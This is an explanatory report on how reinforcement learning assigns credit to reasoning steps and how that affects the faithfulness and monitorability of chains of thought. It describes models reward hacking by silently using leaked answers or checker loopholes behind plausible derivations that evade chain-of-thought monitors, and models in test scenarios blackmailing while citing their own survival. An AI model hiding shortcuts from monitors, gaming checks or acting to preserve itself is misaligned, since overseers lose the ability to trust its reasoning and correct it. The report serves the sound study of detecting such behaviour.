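# Credit for individual reasoning steps in reinforcement learning, and its effect on honest reasoning

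## How reasoning models are trained and why steps need credit

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a sequence led to the reward at the end. When a language model solves problems by writing out its reasoning, the actions are the words of that reasoning, and the reward usually comes from a check on the final answer. The training procedure then has to divide credit for the reward among the parts of the reasoning. How it does so affects how well the model learns to get answers right. It may also affect whether the written reasoning stays an honest record of how the model reached its answer, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to monitor the model.

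### Training a model to reason in text

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. At first, researchers got models to write one by asking for it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made large models write out intermediate steps and answer more accurately. Developers of reasoning models now use reinforcement learning to train them to write long chains of thought.

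*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way of doing this. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem the model wrote 16 responses, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Simple rules scored each response, giving equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside its tags. A correct answer meant matching the known result in mathematics and passing a set of tests in coding. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it began to go back over its own work and try other approaches without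 being shown how.

DeepSeek chose not to train a second model to judge the reasoning on these tasks, because its researchers had seen that learned judges make reward hacking more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers of the reward wanted. Although DeepSeek's recipe is famous for rewarding only outcomes, the company did add some rewards for the reasoning text. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. Late in training, it also used a learned safety score that covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

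### The divisors of 36

The vocabulary is easier to follow with an example, such as asking a model for the sum of the divisors of 36. The model can list the divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36) and add them up to get 91. A faster method uses the prime factorization, 36 = 2² × 3². Every divisor is one of 1, 2 and 4 multiplied by one of 1, 3 and 9, so the sum is (1 + 2 + 4) × (1 + 3 + 9) = 7 × 13 = 91.

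Suppose the model takes the quick way and writes four steps. A step here is a unit of the chain of thought, usually a sentence or paragraph, that receives one credit value.

| Point in the response | What the model has just written | Chance of a correct final answer from here |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 0.40 |
| After step 1 | "We need the sum of all the divisors of 36." | 0.40 |
| After step 2 | "36 = 2² × 3²." | 0.90 |
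| After step 3 | "Let me double-check." | 0.90 |
| After step 4 | "The sum is 7 × 13 = 91." | 1.00 |

The chances are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each one is the share of attempts that would end in 91 if the model continued from that point many times. Restating the question gets the model no closer to the answer. Factoring 36 helps a lot because it makes the quick method obvious, and only a slip could then lead to a wrong answer. In step 3 the model says it will check but doesn't, so the chance stays the same. After step 4 the model only has to copy out the result.

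Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) show a similar pattern in a real response in *VinePPO*. One step was decisive, as every continuation they sampled after it ended in the right answer. Across a set of competition problems, they found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

The language model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule for choosing what to write next. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the end of the text gives the new state, so the only randomness is in which token the model picks. The reward is zero until the model stops writing.

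The same description works if each action is a whole step. In the example, the state after step 2 is the question plus the first two steps, and the next action is writing step 3.

The value of a state, written V(s), is the expected reward if the current policy continues from there. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is the probability of success, so the last column of the table is a list of values. Value depends on the policy as well as on the text. A stronger model given only the same question would start higher than 0.40, and a model's values shift as training changes it.

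The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected reward if the model takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In a chain of thought, each action before the last leads to exactly one new state and brings no immediate reward, so its action value equals the value of that state.

The advantage compares the two:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average at that point, taken over everything the model could write there. After step 1, the model might factor 36 in a third of its attempts, which gives it a 0.90 chance of success. In the other two thirds, it might start listing divisors from memory, forget one, and succeed only 15% of the time. (These figures are invented too.) The average chance of success is then ⅓ × 0.90 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.40, the value in the table. Factoring therefore has a positive advantage and listing has a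 negative one, even though listing sometimes works.

The advantage matters because it sets the size and direction of the training update. The policy gradient, the formula behind most reinforcement learning of language models, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, J(θ) for its expected reward, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) for the probability it gives to action a_t in state s_t. The 𝔼 is an average over responses that the current model writes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that the gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and that the factor in front of it, the advantage, measures how good the action was. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less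 likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect on the update.

Replacing the advantage with the total reward of the response would leave the average update the same. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to one, so making one token likelier makes the others less likely, and adding the same amount to the score of every possible action at a given point cancels out on average. Subtracting V(s) is a shift of this sort, so it changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Training estimates that average from a limited number of sampled responses, and with raw rewards of 0 and 1 the estimates vary a great deal. Lambert notes that the true advantage would in theory give the lowest variance, if someone could compute it accurately.

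### One reward, thousands of tokens

The training procedure has only the text of each response and one number at the end, and it has to work out the advantages from these. This is the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described it as distributing the credit for success among the many decisions involved. They stress that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell a lucky outcome from one that good decisions produced. Their simplest illustration is a small maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the reward. The agent's later choices also come before the reward but have no influence on it.

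Credit is hard to assign in chains of thought because they are long, and a verdict of right or wrong gives only one bit of information about the whole response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that responses run from about 500 tokens for a school word problem to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek at first capped responses at 32,768 tokens and later raised the cap to 65,536.

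The verdict also doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. A correct response may contain a false start that the model later abandoned, and a wrong one may be sound until an error in the last line. In the divisor example, the final answer is 91 and the reward is 1, but that reward doesn't show that the factoring in step 2 was useful or that step 3 contributed nothing to the answer.

There are three main ways to turn the one reward into credit for steps:

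- **Outcome-only credit** takes the score for the final answer and spreads it evenly over every step of the response.
- **Monte Carlo credit** has the model continue several times from before and after a step, and credits the step with the change in the success rate.
- **Learned process rewards** come from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that scores individual steps.

Outcome-only and Monte Carlo credit are both based only on final answers. In principle, their updates move the model in the same direction on average but differ in how noisy they are. A process reward model (PRM) can move it in a different direction, because its scores reflect the labels its developers trained it on, and those labels may not track whether the final answer is correct.

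It isn't obvious that finer credit is worth the trouble. In classical theory, accurate credit is critical when rewards come late, yet methods that give every token of a response the same credit, such as the one used to train DeepSeek-R1, often do very well. Kazemnejad and colleagues explain this by arguing that the usual tool for finer credit, a second network that learns to predict V(s), performs so poorly on reasoning tasks that removing it does little harm. If so, the success of these simpler methods is only weak evidence that more accurate credit wouldn't help.

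### Why the choice may matter for oversight

So far the only thing at stake has been accuracy. But people also use chains of thought to supervise models. It is now typical to have one AI agent review the actions and the reasoning text of another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* points out. Monitorability, in this setting, is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell relevant facts about what the model is doing. (The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for everything an overseer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence.)

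*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal something true about how it reached its answer. The first is that some reasoning has to be written down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers, from the first to the last. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again, so a long enough chain of dependent calculations has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. The second reason is that models tend to reason in text even on tasks where they don't need to. Neither reason is a guarantee, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use words in a private sense, or write down harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part internally.

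When the reward depends only on the answer, training shapes the chain of thought only to the extent that it helps the model reach that answer. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the activity inside the network, which isn't rewarded for its appearance either. A plan to misbehave can then appear in the reasoning even when training would punish the model for showing it in the answer. Rewarding the reasoning itself makes this less likely, because it encourages the model to write steps that look valid or inoffensive, whatever is actually driving its answer.

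Outcome-only training may also carry risks, and step rewards may have safety benefits. Korbak and colleagues warn that large amounts of outcome-only training might make chains of thought drift away from readable English. Because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, they add, pressure on how answers look can also affect the reasoning. They think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some rewards on reasoning could make models substantially safer, which might justify a small loss of monitorability.

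Like a PRM, Monte Carlo credit gives different steps different amounts, but no judge looks at the wording. A step earns credit only if the model succeeds more often after writing it. If the danger lies in rewarding the appearance of reasoning, Monte Carlo credit should share little of it, but it might share more if any pressure on individual steps is a problem.

Credit is also only one of several influences on how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase that control, while better base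 models and some architectural changes increase what a model can do without a chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Better credit for individual steps could at most help with the part of this problem that comes from reinforcement learning, and would not help with a model that no longer needs to write the steps.

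## What it means for a step to be correct, useful, load-bearing or faithful

Whether a credit scheme produces good reasoning depends on what counts as a good step. A step can be correct, useful, load-bearing or faithful, and these properties are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in a textbook solution.

- A step is *correct* if it is valid given what precedes it. It follows from the question and the earlier steps, or adds a true statement that is consistent with them.
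- A step is *useful* if it raises the chance of success, so that its advantage is positive.
- A step is *load-bearing* if the model's final answer depends on its content. A step that reads like reasoning but on which the answer does not depend is *decorative*.
- A step is *faithful* if it reflects how the model in fact reached its answer.

A mathematician could check whether a step is correct without running the model. Whether the step is useful or load-bearing depends on what a particular model does next, so finding out takes experiments. Faithfulness concerns the computation inside the network, which nobody can yet read in full, so every test of it is indirect.

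Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call correctness "validity" and usefulness "utility", and stress that neither implies the other. They report that the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems in one benchmark.

Researchers use the word "faithful" in different ways. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, it most commonly describes text that agrees with its source, meaning the question or the earlier steps. That is closer to what this report calls correctness. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a response as faithful if its answer passes the checker without relying on a hint or loophole, which concerns the answer rather than what the chain of thought discloses.

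### Cases where the properties come apart

In the earlier example about the divisors of 36, the model starts with a 0.40 chance of success. If it writes "36 is a perfect square" and never returns to the point, the remark is correct, but the chance stays at 0.40 and the answer doesn't depend on the remark.

Suppose the model writes "36 = 2² × 3³", which is false, since 2² × 3³ is 108. The step still leads the model to the quick method. If the model usually notices the error, its chance of success might rise to 0.70, so a wrong step can be useful. It is less clear whether the step is load-bearing, because the final sum doesn't use the wrong exponent, but the model might never have tried factoring without this step.

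Anyone who labels steps for training has to decide how to label a flawed step that later reasoning repairs. The labelling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) count such a step as incorrect, even if the reasoning reaches the right answer.

Whether the reasoning is faithful depends on how the model repairs the mistake. If the model writes "wait, that makes 108", the chain of thought records the change of mind. If it goes straight from 2² × 3³ to 7 × 13, something other than the written factorization must have supplied the 13. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) classes a silently corrected mistake as unfaithful, but not a mistake in a step that the model never uses. For *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), researchers planted errors in chains of thought. Some models pointed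 out the error and redid the calculation, while others produced the right value with no visible sign of where it came from.

A step can also be load-bearing without being useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model evaluating a long Boolean expression that it always gets right. Each intermediate result is necessary, since a different one could have led to a wrong answer. But the model was certain to succeed before it wrote any of them, so each has an advantage of zero. The same would be true of the factoring step in a stronger model that factored 36 in every attempt and always reached 91.

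### The leaked answer

The second running example changes only the prompt, adding a note below the question that reads "Answer key: 91". The model takes its answer from the note in every attempt, so its chance of success is 1.00 before it writes anything. It still writes the same neat derivation as in the first example.

| Point in the response | Chance of success, no leak | Chance of success, answer leaked |
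|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| After step 1, restating the question | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| After step 2, "36 = 2² × 3²." | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After step 3, "Let me double-check." | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After step 4, "The sum is 7 × 13 = 91." | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the leak, every step has an advantage of zero. The factoring is still correct, but it is neither useful nor load-bearing. The derivation is also unfaithful, because it presents a multiplication as the source of a number that the model took from the note.

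Copying can be a useful step. Suppose the model uses the note in only one attempt in ten. Its chance of success then starts at 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.46, and writing "The answer key gives 91" raises it to 1.00. The advantage is 0.54, slightly more than the 0.50 for factoring without the leak. The copying step is load-bearing, and it is faithful because it states where the number came from, but it does no mathematics. Once the model has learned to use the note every time, the advantage of copying falls to zero, even though the answer depends on the note just as much.

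Something very similar happens in experiments. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) disguised the correct answer as a problem ID and trained small models on these problems. The models learned to use the ID without mentioning it. In a problem about arranging books on a shelf, one response said that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 is 48. The product is 96, but the leaked answer was 48.

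Du and colleagues directly observed the values flattening. They gave a small reasoning model 100 anecdotes and asked whether the narrator of each was in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the verdict. At least one step clearly shifted the model's chance of reaching its final verdict in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it.

A chance of 1.00 at the start doesn't prove that the model is cheating, since a strong model would also always get the divisors of 36 right by honest work. One can tell the two apart by changing the note to a wrong number, say 90. Wang and colleagues labelled their hacked responses by checking whether the model failed when the hint was wrong.

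### Running the model again from a step

Researchers can measure a step's usefulness directly by resampling from before and after it, as in Monte Carlo credit. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at every step of several thousand solutions to math problems. In one solution, the model wondered twice, in almost the same way, whether it had made an error. One of these remarks had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the other uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

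Few steps moved the chance by more than 0.1; for one small model, 1.8% did. Language models did poorly at identifying these steps from the text alone, and even models trained for the task missed most of the important steps in correct solutions.

Most of these figures concern the chance that the model reaches the same answer as before, whether or not that answer is right. This is sensible if the aim is to explain a response, but it means a step that commits the model to a mistake can score as highly as one that solves the problem.

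Resampling also misses steps that the model would have written anyway. If the model nearly always factors 36 next, it will usually write the factoring step again after that step is removed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls such sentences overdetermined, and keeps only the continuations in which the replacement sentence means something different. Du and colleagues object that when the model is almost certain what to write, few such continuations remain and the estimate becomes very noisy.

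The missing content can also return several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the chain of thought, then measured how much the outcome had changed. They tested scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to save themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed anyone. Sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect. The remarks about survival therefore seem to have played little part in the decision, though a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

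### Changing a step

Researchers can also test dependence by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes to match. If they change step 2 to "36 = 2² × 3³" and the model then answers 7 × 40 = 280, the answer depended on that step.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned this into a number, the True-Thinking Score:

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\mathrm{ATE}_{\mathrm{nec}}(s)|+|\mathrm{ATE}_{\mathrm{suf}}(s)|\right)$$

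The average treatment effect (ATE) here is the difference in the model's confidence in its original answer between the intact step and a version with slightly altered numbers. The researchers measured it once with the earlier steps intact (ATE_nec, for necessity) and once with the numbers in those steps altered too (ATE_suf, for sufficiency). The second measurement is meant to catch steps like a genuine double-check, which changes nothing when the earlier work is right but could correct the answer when it is wrong.

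On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lower-scoring half of another large model's steps left its accuracy mostly intact, which is some evidence that the model doesn't need low-scoring steps.

But the score may understate the importance of early steps, because Zhao and colleagues made the model answer immediately after the step being scored. A model that has just factored 36 may be unable to produce 91 without further steps, whether or not the exponents are right, so the most important step in the divisor example could score low. This might partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate and built it mainly for mathematics.

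Another problem with editing a step by hand is that the model would not have written the altered text itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. Sometimes a model explicitly corrects the edit. In an example from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a planted arithmetic error a typo and calculated the right figure. An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that the model did not use the step or that it found and corrected the mistake.

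### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer immediately, whereas resampling lets it keep reasoning. After step 2 of the original example, the chance of success is 0.90 if the model continues, but it might be only 0.30 if the model has to answer immediately.

Wang and colleagues detected models that exploit leaked answers by forcing them to answer early. Their method, TRACE, cuts the chain of thought at various points, measures the average reward of the forced answers at each point, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A model that already has the answer earns high reward from the earliest cuts. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE distinguished hacked from honest responses with an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) near 1.0 in one setup, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger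 model that read the chain of thought.

In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the forced answers with the model's own final answer, so they didn't need a reward. They ran 50 school word problems with and without the line "Hint: the answer is X". The typical response settled on its final answer after 3% of the reasoning with the hint and after 73% without it. The study was small and used one small model. On some easy problems the model settled early even without a hint, so an early answer shows that the model had the answer but not where it got it.

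Two further measures come from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) is based on early answers:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, p_k is the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has only the question and the first k tokens, and p_T is that probability with the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and at most 1 when measured in bits.

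Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forced answer in the original example is 91 with probability 0.10 after step 1, 0.30 after steps 2 and 3, and 1.00 after step 4. If the reasoning is cut only at the ends of steps, the divergences are about 0.76, 0.49, 0.49 and 0 bits, and the CIR is their average, 0.44. With the leaked answer, the probability is 1.00 at every point, so the CIR is 0.

*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain of thought. A second model, the verifier, then predicts the answer twice from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise.

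In the leaked-answer example, the verifier is still given "7 × 13" and will answer 91 either way, so the SR is 1. The derivation is checkable but has no causal importance. Yu and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen, when a model's answer depends heavily on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

CIR is an average over the whole chain of thought, so it can't show which step mattered. It will also be low for an easy problem that the model can solve without a chain of thought. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is lenient, because a chain of thought can score 1 with some of the necessary steps missing. A model could also raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues added a stricter version, SR−, which removes paraphrases of the question before scoring. They found that training on outcomes alone does not reliably raise CIR or SR.

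### Checking whether the model mentions a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the hint changes the model's answer, the response passes if the chain of thought mentions the hint and fails if it doesn't.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), at least 80% of the responses that followed a hint didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission makes an account incomplete but not necessarily false. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis, the answer changed for many of the responses that had left out the hint, up to 60% of them for one model, so those answers did depend on the written reasoning.

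They also sampled each response many times. For one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention the hint was close to 90%. For hints hidden in the prompt's formatting, extra samples barely raised this chance. Even the 90% figure is of little use to someone monitoring a model with only one chain of thought to read.

Macar and colleagues examined how a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. They pasted longer and longer portions of such reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have affected many small choices along the way. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of the leaked-answer example,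 because the steps are load-bearing but omit the hint that influenced them.

It is difficult to tell from a single response whether a hint changed the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a model that guesses among four options without a hint, and so picks any given option 25% of the time. With a hint, it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint clearly has a large effect, but some of those answers could still be lucky guesses, and nobody can tell which. Comparing answers with and without a hint is therefore better suited to estimating rates over many responses than to judging one.

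*Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier work found these tests disagree, which isn't surprising given how much they differ. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models, one of which acknowledged hints far more often than the other (89% against 54%). They also measured how much each model's answers changed when the answer could no longer draw on the chain of thought. By this measure, the model that acknowledged hints more often depended less on its reasoning. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable. That may be so, but if Zaman and Srivastava are right, mentioning hints is a doubtful standard for judging it. The tests may disagree because the first measures openness about hints and the second measures dependence on reasoning.

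### Faithfulness and monitorability

OpenAI's researchers have largely set faithfulness aside as a goal. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. They think a chain of thought need not be fully faithful for monitoring to be useful, and that full faithfulness is "operationally hard or impossible to measure".

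They illustrate this with a model doing long multiplication. If the model uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down, its chain of thought isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that also knows the fact can still follow the work. Faithfulness isn't enough for monitorability either, because monitorability also depends on the monitor. A monitor that can't read French can't use a faithful chain of thought written in French.

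It is also easier to test, because the researcher picks one property of the model's behaviour and checks whether a monitor can predict it. For the leaked answer, the property might be whether the model relied on the note. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three ways to get the ground truth:

- Add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and see how the model's behaviour changes.
- Use problems with only a few known routes to the answer, so that a model that gets the answer right has almost certainly taken one of them.
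- Set tasks whose outcome gives the behaviour away. If a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

The score is usually the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25.

This makes monitorability a more practical but narrower target. A good score applies only to the properties tested and the monitor used, whereas a fully faithful chain of thought could also reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to look for.

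## Outcome-only rewards give every step the same credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular way to train a model using only the scores of its final answers. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares several responses to the same question instead of using a second network to predict V(s), and it gives every token of a response the same credit.

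### How GRPO works

For each question, training goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses.
2. A checker scores each response, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are.
5. It uses the resulting number as the advantage of every token in that response.

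For token t of response i, in a group of G responses with scores R₁ to R_G, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain t, so it makes no difference where in the response a token stands.

Suppose the model answers the divisor question ten times, without the leaked answer, and gets 91 in four of them. The average score is 0.40. Each correct response gets 1 − 0.40 = +0.60, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.49, changes these to +1.22 and −0.82. This scales the whole group by the same factor and doesn't change how one step compares with another, so this report uses the undivided figures from here on.

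Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also leave out the division, and they show that the uniform credit comes from GRPO measuring every token against the group average. That average estimates the value of the starting point, before the model has written anything. A step's true advantage instead compares the chance of success just after the step with the chance just before it.

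| Step in the correct response | True advantage | GRPO credit | GRPO credit, answer leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "We need the sum of all the divisors of 36." | 0 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 2. "36 = 2² × 3²." | +0.50 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 3. "Let me double-check." | 0 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 4. "The sum is 7 × 13 = 91." | +0.10 | +0.60 | 0 |

The true advantages add up to 0.60, because the chance of success rises from 0.40 to 1.00 over the response. GRPO gives the full 0.60 to every step instead of dividing it among them. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's credit into the part that token contributed and the part other tokens contributed, which it treats as noise. The factoring step contributed 0.50 of the 0.60 it receives, while all of the credit for "Let me double-check" comes from other steps.

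Correct steps are also penalized when a response fails. If the model factors 36 correctly and then writes 7 × 13 = 81, the factoring gets the same −0.40 as every other step. *TACO* (2026) describes this problem in models that call tools, where a good early call loses credit because a later one makes the answer wrong.

These errors cancel out on average. After the factoring, the model succeeds 90% of the time whether or not it says it will double-check, so over enough responses the remark receives the same average credit as whatever the model might have written instead. But each update uses a limited number of responses, and within one update the remark is reinforced or discouraged along with the rest of its response. On average, GRPO also doesn't train the model to drop the remark. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), which aims to reduce redundant reasoning, therefore gives more credit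 to steps whose information is used later in the solution.

### The leaked answer under GRPO

When the prompt contains the note "Answer key: 91" and the model always uses it, all ten responses succeed. The average score is 1, so every step of every response earns 0. Mishra and colleagues point out that a question contributes nothing to the update if the whole group succeeds or the whole group fails. Some versions of GRPO, including the one *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, discard such groups.

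Training rewards the shortcut earlier, while the model is still learning to use it. Suppose, as before, that the model uses the note in one attempt in ten, which makes the average score 0.46. Attempts that use the note always succeed and get +0.54. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, so they average 0.4 × 0.54 − 0.6 × 0.46 = −0.06. Training therefore moves the model towards using the note.

The model can use the note openly, by writing "The answer key gives 91", or silently, by writing out the neat derivation and taking the number from the note. Either way, every step gets +0.54. Which habit the model learns probably depends on what it tended to write before reinforcement learning, and a model pretrained on many worked solutions may well tend to write a derivation. Once the model uses the note every time, training on this question no longer changes it, whichever habit it has learned.

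### The argument that unscored reasoning stays honest

The case for leaving the chain of thought out of the reward can be put as a short argument:

1. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text.
2. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to disguise its reasoning.
3. Without an incentive to disguise it, the text reflects the computation that produces the answer.

A pure outcome reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text, but GRPO still uses that reward to train every token of the text. When the answer is correct, the update makes everything the model wrote on the way to it more likely, including filler, false statements and derivations that had nothing to do with the answer.

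A pure outcome reward gives no bonus for disguising a shortcut, and in the example above it gave none for admitting to one either. This is still an advantage over a reward that punishes the model for admitting to a shortcut, but silence about shortcuts can persist or spread even without pressure to hide them.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the text reflects the model's computation because the model has no incentive to disguise it. If the reward doesn't depend on the text, it also doesn't depend on whether the text stays informative. The model might stop relying on its reasoning, or come to use words in unusual ways, without losing any reward. On this account, the reasoning stays informative because the model needs it as working memory, and that need varies from task to task. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* notes that researchers often claim this kind of training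 improves reasoning when they have mainly measured whether final answers are correct.

### Shortcuts behind a plausible derivation

In the experiments with disguised problem IDs, models learned to use a leaked answer without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues trained these models with RLOO, which, like GRPO, gives every part of a response the same credit, and their detection scores showed the same trend with GRPO. They also built a loophole into the checker so that it accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The models learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. In one response, the reasoning reached 115,200 and the model submitted −115,200. A monitor that read the chain of thought did badly at detecting these cases because the reasoning looked normal. Cutting the reasoning short worked better because the model already gave negative answers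 at the early cuts.

In coding problems, Wang and colleagues put the solution in the prompt and told the model not to cheat, and to say so if it used the solution. The truncation test detected the resulting shortcuts with an F1 score of about 0.6. The monitor's score stayed below 0.1, which the researchers attributed to chains of thought that justified the copied solution after the fact.

In another experiment, only about a quarter of the mathematics problems included the leaked answer, and the model still learned to use it where it was available.

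One of their results supports the working-memory argument. They replaced the leaked number with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12, and varied the number of operations. The model took longer to exploit hints with more operations, but it eventually earned nearly full reward with all of them. A large monitor could catch the model when the hint took several operations to work out, because the model had to write the calculation down, but the monitor failed when the model could copy the number directly. So outcome-only training seems to leave a shortcut visible when using it requires written work, which the easiest shortcuts don't.

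The truncation test has its own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues judge whether a response reaches its answer suspiciously early by comparing its score with the model's average score before training, so the test is less sensitive if the model already took shortcuts then. A model that has learned to keep writing after it could already give the answer will also look suspicious, even on problems it solves honestly.

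Shortcuts are common in stronger models too, even when nobody has leaked the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reach correct answers on science benchmarks. They count a solution as hacked if it gets the right answer but replaces the essential step with guessing, searching or an unsupported assertion. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that number until it found six with the right product.

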